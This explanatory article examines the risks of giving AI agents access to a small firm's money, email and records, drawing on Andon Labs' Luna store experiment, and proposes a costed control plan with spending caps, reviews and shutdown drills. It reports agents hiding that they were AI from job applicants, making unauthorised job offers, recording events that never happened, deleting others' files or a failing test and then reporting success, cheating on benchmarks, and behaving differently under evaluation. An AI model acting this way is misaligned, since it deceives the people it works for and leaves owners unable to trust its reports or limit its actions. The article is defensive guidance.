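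The lease alone commits Andon Labs to 36 payments of $7,500, or $270,000, which is 2.7 times Luna's budget. If Luna had spent its whole budget by the end of the fifth month, the landlord could still have expected another $232,500. People at Andon Labs signed that lease knowing what it would cost. The danger for a small firm is that an agent could make a similar commitment itself by accepting a supplier's terms in an email.

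Hiring is another commitment of this kind. Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. At $24 an hour, a full-time employee earns almost $50,000 a year. A payment limit does not cover a job offer, because no money moves when the agent makes it. Claudius, which had no authority to employ anyone, had earlier tried to make a hire at the office shop. After an employee reported shoplifting, it offered that person a job as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

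An agent's treatment of staff and applicants can also create legal claims. Luna did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked, because it expected this to put them off. According to an April headline linked from *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026), the store was paying its female employees less. A discrimination claim could cost far more than the balance on a company card.

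Andon Labs limits these risks by employing the workers itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the workers have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. The company also says it would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. But as the employer, Andon Labs is responsible for whatever Luna promises or does to them. A five-person firm would have the same responsibility for its agent, without a research team to read the agent's messages.

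### The forgotten attendance rule

Luna wrote a staff handbook six days before it hired its first employee, according to TechFeed's summary of an article from the news site The Decoder. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those shifts, the employee was working alone and opened the store 68 minutes late. At that rate of lateness, the employee should have received a written warning after about four shifts.

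Luna formally recorded only six of the 17. Andon Labs says the handbook had "disappeared" from the agent's memory. An agent's model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent that works for months has to save notes and look them up later. A saved rule has no effect unless the agent looks it up, and nothing in Luna's daily work forced it to open the handbook when someone was late.

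Andon Labs had to start the process by telling Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning. It recommended dismissal after more prompting, including a reminder that it had already given warnings, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. So it had lost track of its own warnings as well as the rule. Staff at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal in August.

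The Star reports that when Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models, the most advanced ones reached the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. This is one more sign, though from a single case, that leading models tend to decide alike. It is not much evidence that the decision was right, because a suggestion that someone may not be "the right fit" points toward an answer. Barmann thought that people had led Luna to its decision.

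An agent's notes can also record events that never happened. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius claimed to be a person who would deliver products in a blue blazer. Its notes later described a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic confirms that the meeting never happened. An owner who finds "supplier confirmed new bank details by phone" in an agent's notes should therefore check the phone log.

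Repeating the rule in the agent's instructions would have helped Luna, but a trigger outside the agent is more reliable. Time-clock software can count late arrivals and email the owner after the third, whether or not the agent has read the handbook. The bank's approved payee list will still apply after six months, when an instruction about new suppliers may be buried under thousands of emails.

The accounts differ on which model lost track of the rule. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed name the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Luna may have changed models between April and August. The iPad in KQED's photograph shows the name Claude Fable 5.2, a stronger model than either. Every model used in Project Vend is now several generations old. Newer models will probably give away fewer items such as metal cubes. It is less certain that they will apply an old rule without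 a reminder, because that also depends on how the surrounding software saves and retrieves notes.

In September, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a version of its platform that lets people hand a business over to agents with access to email, phone and banking.

### When the agent is offline

Customers at Andon Market pick up a telephone, tell Luna what they want, and pay once it has entered the sale. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline. The employee at the counter was not authorized to accept cash, a card or a payment app. The Next Web reports that the sale took about two weeks of email, with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and that the mugs arrived broken.

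The arrangement was still in place in September, when the clerk was not allowed to sell SFGATE's reporter a can of Olipop, a brand of soda. Luna first told the reporter that the store did not sell lollipops, then corrected itself and took the payment.

Maximum loss measures what an agent can spend or destroy, so it leaves out losses from an outage. If a shop takes $600 a day and its agent is offline for two days, it loses up to $1,200 in sales even though the agent did nothing wrong. The potential loss grows with every task that only the agent can perform. The same outage at a firm whose agent handles payroll could leave five people unpaid.

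Letting the clerk take payments would have solved the problem at Andon Market, but it would also have made skimming easier. Card payments that go straight to the store's account reduce that risk, because the bank has its own record of each sale. The clerk could use a card reader only when the agent is down, and the owner could compare the bank's record with the stock afterwards.

Staff also need to know enough to take over. One worker told Pirate Wires (*the first human fired by ai*, 2026) that his manager was "a damn near non-entity," and another told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store himself. These employees could probably have kept the shop open without Luna if someone had given them permission to sell. At a firm where the agent has long done all the invoicing, permission would be enough only if someone on staff had also done the invoicing from time to time.

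## A worked control plan for a five-person firm

Andon Labs could afford to let its store lose money as an experiment, but few small firms can. Suppose a five-person firm repairs restaurant kitchen equipment, takes in $2 million a year and keeps $80,000 in the bank. One AI agent can access the firm's email, accounting software, bank account, shared files and customer database. The owner can spend two hours a week overseeing the agent.

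The plan needs a few more assumptions, which a real owner should replace with the firm's own numbers. The firm makes $200,000 a year in profit. It has 2,500 customers on file and pays about 15 supplier bills a week, totaling $20,000. An employee's time costs $40 an hour, and the owner's is worth $100 an hour. The firm loses $8,000 in revenue on a day when nobody can work.

### Five connections before any changes

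| Connection | Worst plausible action | Maximum loss | Time to discovery | Reversible? | Cheapest control outside the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Sends the whole balance to a stranger | $80,000 | A day or two, when a payment fails | Seldom | A separate account holding $2,000 |
| Customer database | Sends all 2,500 records to a stranger | $40,000 | Possibly never | No | A separate list of current customers only |
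| Email | Accepts a two-year equipment lease | $36,000 | About a month, when the first bill arrives | Only if the lessor agrees | Permission to write drafts but not to send |
| Files | Deletes the shared folders and their backups | $20,000 | Hours | Only from an outside copy | A nightly copy with another company |
| Accounting | Enters false records for a year | $16,000 | Up to a year, at tax time | Yes, with a lot of work | A monthly reconciliation by an outside accountant |

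The banking figure is the account balance, assuming the account has no overdraft and the agent can't use a company card. The lease costs $1,500 a month for 24 months. Recreating the files takes 100 hours of staff time and stops work for two days. Rebuilding a year's books takes an accountant 160 hours at $100 an hour.

The data figure is the least certain. It includes $10 per customer for letters and phone calls, plus $15,000 for a lawyer and an investigator. If the records include door codes for restaurants that the firm visits after hours, one burglary could cost more than the entire estimate.

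The five losses add up to $192,000, or 96% of a year's profit. Adding them is reasonable because they could happen together. An attacker who takes over the agent, or gets it to obey a prompt injection, can use every connection the agent has.

### The cash limit

The owner opens an account at another bank, puts $2,000 in it and gives the agent access to that account only. Each Friday the owner reviews the week's payments, then tops the account back up to $2,000. This cuts the most cash the firm can lose in a week from $80,000 to $2,000. The review has to include pending payments, because otherwise the owner could miss a theft that has not yet reached the statement and refill the account in time for a second one.

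The limit applies to each refill, so a misuse that the owner keeps missing costs more every week:

cash loss = $2,000 × weeks until discovery

After 52 weeks the loss is $104,000, which is more than the balance the new account was meant to protect. The misuse could last that long, since the median fraud in the ACFE survey lasted 12 months. An owner who accepts Harbor Office Supply as a real supplier in March will probably accept it in April too, so the weekly reviews are not independent. If they were, and each had a one-in-four chance of catching the misuse, discovery would take four weeks on average and the loss would be $8,000.

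Having a second person check different evidence protects the firm better than having the owner check more carefully. If an outside accountant asks each month what every new supplier delivered, misuse that the owner has accepted should last about five weeks at most and cost $10,000.

Keeping the weekly refill small can also help expose misuse. Suppose 12 of the firm's 15 weekly bills are small and total $1,800, and the refill covers them with $200 to spare. If the agent wastes more than $200 in a week, a real supplier goes unpaid and will complain. Misuse that stays within the spare $200 can still cost the firm up to $10,400 a year. This check works only if suppliers have the owner's phone number, because the agent reads the firm's email and could hide a complaint.

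The other three bills total about $18,200 a week, far more than the small account holds. The agent can prepare the payments, but the owner has to release them from the main account. This takes perhaps ten minutes a week, and a bill that arrives while the owner is away has to wait.

### The losses that remain

The firm makes four other changes. The agent gets a list of the 250 customers with open jobs, and the list leaves out door codes. The agent drafts emails for an employee to send, while the booking software sends routine appointment confirmations from a fixed template. The firm sends a copy of its files and database to another company every night. The accountant reconciles the books every month and locks that month's entries with a password the agent doesn't have.

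| Connection | Maximum loss before | Maximum loss after | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | $80,000 | $2,000 | The agent empties the small account |
| Customer database | $40,000 | $17,500 | The 250 current records leak |
| Email | $36,000 | $3,000 | An employee sends a quote without reading it |
| Files | $20,000 | $4,200 | The firm loses a day's files and half a day's work |
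| Accounting | $16,000 | $1,300 | The accountant has to redo one month |
| Total | $192,000 | $28,000 | |

The changes cut the total loss by 85%, assuming that the owner's weekly review catches bad payments. Leaked data accounts for more than 60% of the remaining loss. Cutting the list from 2,500 records to 250 lowers the loss from a leak by only 56%, because the firm would have to pay the lawyer and the investigator either way. The agent's inbox may also contain years of customers' messages, so the estimate is valid only if the firm moves old mail to where the agent can't access it.

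An agent's promises are harder to cap than its payments. Whether an email from an agent binds the firm may depend on what the recipient could reasonably believe about the agent's authority. The owner can tell suppliers in writing that only a contract the owner has signed commits the firm, but a new supplier won't have seen that notice. An agent that is only allowed to write drafts could also still click "accept" on a supplier's website, so staff should keep the ordering logins to themselves. The remaining $3,000 is the most an employee may quote for a job without asking the owner.

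Some email services combine permission to draft with permission to send. The owner can check whether theirs does by telling the agent to send a test message. If it arrives, only the written instruction limits the agent's sending.

The $1,300 for false records covers repairing the books but not decisions the owner made based on them. Suppose the agent records $5,000 of parts under the wrong job. The job they were used for then looks $5,000 more profitable than it was, and the owner may offer the same price to the next three customers. A bank reconciliation won't reveal this, since the total spent on parts is correct. The accountant would have to compare the records for a few jobs with the technicians' notes.

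### Insurance

Insurance can cover part of the remaining loss, but policies differ on AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026 that remove generative AI from general liability cover. That cover pays for injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation, so a firm whose policy has the exclusion might not be covered if the agent's email defamed a competitor. Stolen money usually falls under crime or cyber insurance. Crime policies commonly define an employee as a natural person, so it is doubtful that cover for employee theft includes an agent.

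Some insurers sell cover for AI losses. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for legal claims over AI tools that perform badly. Such a policy is aimed at harm to customers and might not replace money the agent sent to the wrong account.

A policy with a $10,000 deductible would pay nothing for four of the five remaining losses and $7,500 for the data leak. Its main value to this firm is against a loss much larger than the plan assumes, such as a lawsuit after a burglary. Before paying for it, the owner should get the broker's written answers to these questions:

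- Does any policy the firm holds exclude losses that involve AI?
- If the agent pays a false invoice, does the policy treat this as fraud or as a payment the firm chose to make?
- Does the cover require particular checks, such as phoning a supplier before changing its bank details?

The firm also has to describe its controls accurately on the insurance application. If it says that two people approve every payment when the agent holds one of the logins, the insurer may refuse a claim.

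### Ranking the steps

The table ranks the steps by the loss each one avoids per dollar of first-year cost, counting the owner's time at $100 an hour.

| Step | Loss avoided | Owner's hours | Other cost | Loss avoided per owner hour | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate $2,000 account | $78,000 | 16 | $120 | $4,900 | $45 |
| Weekly check of payments and payees | $102,000 | 26 | $0 | $3,900 | $39 |
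| Nightly copy with another company | $15,800 | 8 | $60 | $2,000 | $18 |
| Email drafts only | $33,000 | 2 | $1,730 | $16,500 | $17 |
| Shorter customer list | $22,500 | 18 | $0 | $1,250 | $13 |
| Monthly reconciliation by an accountant | $14,700 | 3 | $2,400 | $4,900 | $5 |

The $102,000 for the weekly check is the difference between one week and 52 weeks of misuse of the small account. It can't be added to the $78,000 from the first row, because the two steps address different events. The check also depends on the account's $2,000 limit, without which it could come days after the whole $80,000 was gone.

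An owner who is short of time would start with email drafts, which take the owner only two hours to set up. Staff would then spend about 43 hours a year reading and sending the drafts, assuming 50 drafts a week at a minute each.

The loss avoided per dollar also gives the break-even point. The separate account costs $1,720 in the first year, so it is worth having if the agent would otherwise empty the main account more than once in 45 years. The accountant costs $2,700. On the figures in the table, that is worth spending only if a year of false records would otherwise happen about every five years, which seems more often than is likely. But the accountant also backs up the weekly check. If that check fails, the accountant would find the problem after five weeks instead of 52, saving another $94,000. This makes the monthly reconciliation a much better purchase than its last place suggests.

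Together, the six steps cost about $11,600 in the first year, including 73 hours of the owner's time. The table omits one useful step, removing unused connections and old access tokens, because its value is hard to estimate. It takes about an hour every three months and has no other cost.

### A weekly routine

The routine takes about an hour every Friday:

1. Log in to both banks directly and read the week's payments, including pending ones (10 minutes).
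2. Phone any supplier that is new or has changed its account number, before adding it to the bank's approved payee list (20 minutes).
3. Release the large bills, then top up the small account (15 minutes).
4. Read the activity logs for deletions, exports and changes to permissions, then check 20 other actions at random (15 minutes).

The refill comes after the first two steps so that the agent's payments stop if the owner forgets the review. If the owner is ill for two weeks, the small account runs out of money and a few suppliers are paid late. An automatic refill would prevent these delays, but it would also let the misuse continue until someone checked.

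The owner's remaining tasks are less frequent. Updating the agent's customer list takes an hour a month, and reading the accountant's report takes 15 minutes. Every three months, the owner spends an hour restoring a file from the outside copy and 90 minutes on a shutdown drill. In the first year, all of the owner's work, including 15 hours of setup, takes 92 of the 104 hours available. A serious mistake by the agent would quickly use up the 12 spare hours.

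### A shutdown drill

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in advice reprinted by New Business, says organizations' response plans should cover an agent's failure, misuse and loss of control. A five-person firm can do this on one printed page that lists every service the agent can reach, how to cut off its access, and the bank's phone number. Someone other than the owner should run a drill using the page, since the owner may be unreachable during a real incident.

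1. An employee picks up the page and starts a timer.
2. The employee revokes the agent's access to all five services and checks that it can no longer open a file.
3. The employee calls the bank and asks what it would need to freeze the small account.
4. The staff work without the agent for an hour. They prepare a bill, book a repair, send an invoice and look up a customer.
5. The owner reconnects the agent to one service at a time, with the bank last.

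The firm can use the time recorded in the drill to estimate how many customers a leak would expose. If the agent is sending a stranger two private records a minute, 90 customers are exposed if the shutdown takes 45 minutes, and 20 if it takes ten. A fast export would finish before anyone could start the shutdown, so the firm needs the shorter customer list as well as the drill. The third step often reveals a practical problem, such as a bank that will talk only to the owner. The fourth shows whether staff have permission to do the agent's normal work.

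### How much the choice of model matters

The firm can also lower the chance of a loss by choosing a better model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, went online on December 1, 2026. One test, covering 20 models, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repetitions of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

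| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Small differences mean little, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A company's name is not a reliable guide to how its models behave either, since Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. An agent that still runs on an older model may therefore behave quite differently from one that runs on the current model.

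These rates do not predict how often an agent will cheat at work. Gray Swan counts whole runs, each of which may contain many actions, so if the firm's agent takes 400 actions a week, multiplying 400 by 0.8% or 62.8% does not estimate how many will be bad. A test for cheating also has to give the agent an opportunity to cheat, and most office tasks offer no tempting shortcut.

Suppose the agent does 100 tasks a week and two of them offer such a shortcut. If the test rates held, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about once every 62 weeks, Claude Opus 5.5 once every 12 weeks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash five times every four weeks. An owner can't know whether the number of tasks with a shortcut is two or 20, so the comparison between models is more useful than any single rate, though it too could change with different tasks, instructions or software.

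Tests have other weaknesses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. NIST points out that a test with loopholes may not measure what its designers intended, so the results may not apply elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its own tests, and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them, which removes one source of error. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

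Evidence from real work is more useful to an owner. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organization Transluce. Agents severely overstated their success in about 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a software test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. An accounting agent could similarly delete a transaction it can't match and report that the books agree. But these rates come from programming, where an agent often has to get a test to pass, so they aren't the rates for a repair firm either.

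We can't calculate the missing rate from collections of complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user-reported incidents, and an AI classifier rated 3.4% of them as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. That figure is a share of complaints, and as with Cyera's collection, the total number of sessions is unknown.

A model that rarely cheats may still be easy to deceive. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant in Gray Swan's prompt injection tests, even though they cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An agent that reads strangers' email needs a model that both rarely cheats and resists prompt injection. Switching models changes how often the firm can expect a loss, but the maximum loss stays at $28,000 with the controls and $192,000 without them.

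### What the official guidance asks

National cyber security agencies have published advice for small businesses and advice on agents, but mostly in separate documents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) addresses small businesses, but it covers hackers who use AI to find weaknesses in websites and attack many victims at once. *Artificial intelligence for small business*, which the Directorate wrote with New Zealand's cyber security agency and an Australian small-business council, covers chatbots and other online AI tools. It advises involving a person in high-stakes decisions but has no plan for an agent that can pay bills.

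The six agencies' guidance on agents is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. Some of its recommendations, such as making agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code, are beyond a firm with no technical staff. Others are easy to adopt. The agencies want the people who run a system, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. The repair firm's rent is the same every month, so a standing order at the bank can pay it with no risk of prompt injection.

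The agencies recommend giving an agent little access at first and adding more as the organization gains experience. The repair firm could let its agent read invoices and calendars in the first month, draft emails in the second, and pay small bills from the third. In the agencies' scenario of the hijacked purchasing agent, the organization had checked the agent's permissions only at installation. The quarterly drill is a convenient time for the repair firm to recheck its own agent's permissions.

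In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested alerts for unusual behavior, logs of actions and results, and a way to halt an agent. The plan includes logs and a shutdown but relies solely on the bank and the other services for alerts. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI for Small & Medium-Sized Businesses* introduces a guide for firms like this one, with basic controls on the data and systems that agents can reach.

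Even with every control in place, the plan departs from the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying a $150 bill from a $2,000 account arguably qualifies, but handling customers' records does not. An owner who goes ahead accepts a risk that all six agencies advise against, and should be able to say what the firm gains by it.

### Three policies compared

The firm could refuse to give any agent broad access, buy a managed product, or run its own controls. To compare these options, suppose an agent with unrestricted access saves the staff 20 hours a week, worth $41,600 a year.

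| Policy | Staff hours saved per week | Value of those hours per year | Software | Oversight, first year | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse broad access | 6 | $12,480 | $240 | $1,000 | $11,240 |
| Supplier's managed product | 14 | $29,120 | $3,600 | $2,600 | $22,920 |
| The firm's own controls | 18 | $37,440 | $1,200 | $13,510 | $22,730 |
| Broad access without controls | 20 | $41,600 | $1,200 | $0 | $40,400 |

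The hours saved are guesses, and they determine the result. The oversight cost of the firm's own controls includes the six steps, the random checks and the drills.

A firm that refuses broad access can still use AI to write letters, explain a manual or check a spreadsheet that someone uploads. It gives up 14 of the 20 hours, because employees have to copy information in and out by hand. In exchange, nobody can use the agent to empty the bank account or delete the files. Data can still leak, so the firm needs a rule about what staff may upload. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a contractor who uploaded names, contact details and health records from a government program to an AI system in early 2025, causing a notifiable data breach.

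A managed product might read invoices, match them to payments and answer routine questions, with permissions that the supplier has already restricted. The supplier fixes faults and watches for attacks, which the repair firm can't do well itself. But the firm gives up tasks that the product doesn't support and depends on a company whose security it can't inspect. One break-in at a supplier can expose hundreds of customers on the same day, as the Drift thefts showed.

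If the supplier's contract limits its liability to a year's fees, the firm can recover at most $3,600 of a $40,000 loss from a data leak. The Australian small-business guide tells owners to find out what data a tool collects, where it is stored, who owns it and whether the supplier will use it to train models. It also recommends contract terms on data protection, notice of breaches and guaranteed service. A five-person firm has little power to negotiate these terms, but it can choose between suppliers that publish them.

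Running its own controls lets the firm keep the most useful tasks and change suppliers without starting again, but it also takes the most attention. In the table, its value is $190 below the managed product's, a difference far too small to settle the choice. The firm's own controls become about $1,500 cheaper after the first year, when the setup is done. But the whole advantage disappears if the owner stops doing the Friday review, and the largest possible loss from the small account grows by $2,000 with every refill.

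The table leaves out losses, so broad access without controls looks best in it. The controls cost the firm $17,670 a year, including the two hours a week of lost usefulness, and lower the maximum loss by $164,000. They pay for themselves if the worst case would otherwise happen more than about once in nine years. Nobody has the data to say whether it would. Still, averaging losses over the years understates the case for controls, because a firm that loses $80,000 in one afternoon may not be able to pay its staff and suppliers long enough to benefit from eight good years. An owner who finds the full plan too expensive can start with the separate account, the weekly check and the nightly copy, which together cost $5,180.

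Refusing to deploy an agent makes most sense for a firm that holds medical records or, like Choice Escrow, other people's money, because one leak or theft could cost many times its annual profit. A managed product suits an owner who knows that the Friday review will lapse in the busy season. The firm's own controls suit an owner who already reads the bank statement every week. Under any of these policies, a nightly backup stored with another company is worth $860 a year, because employees also delete files.
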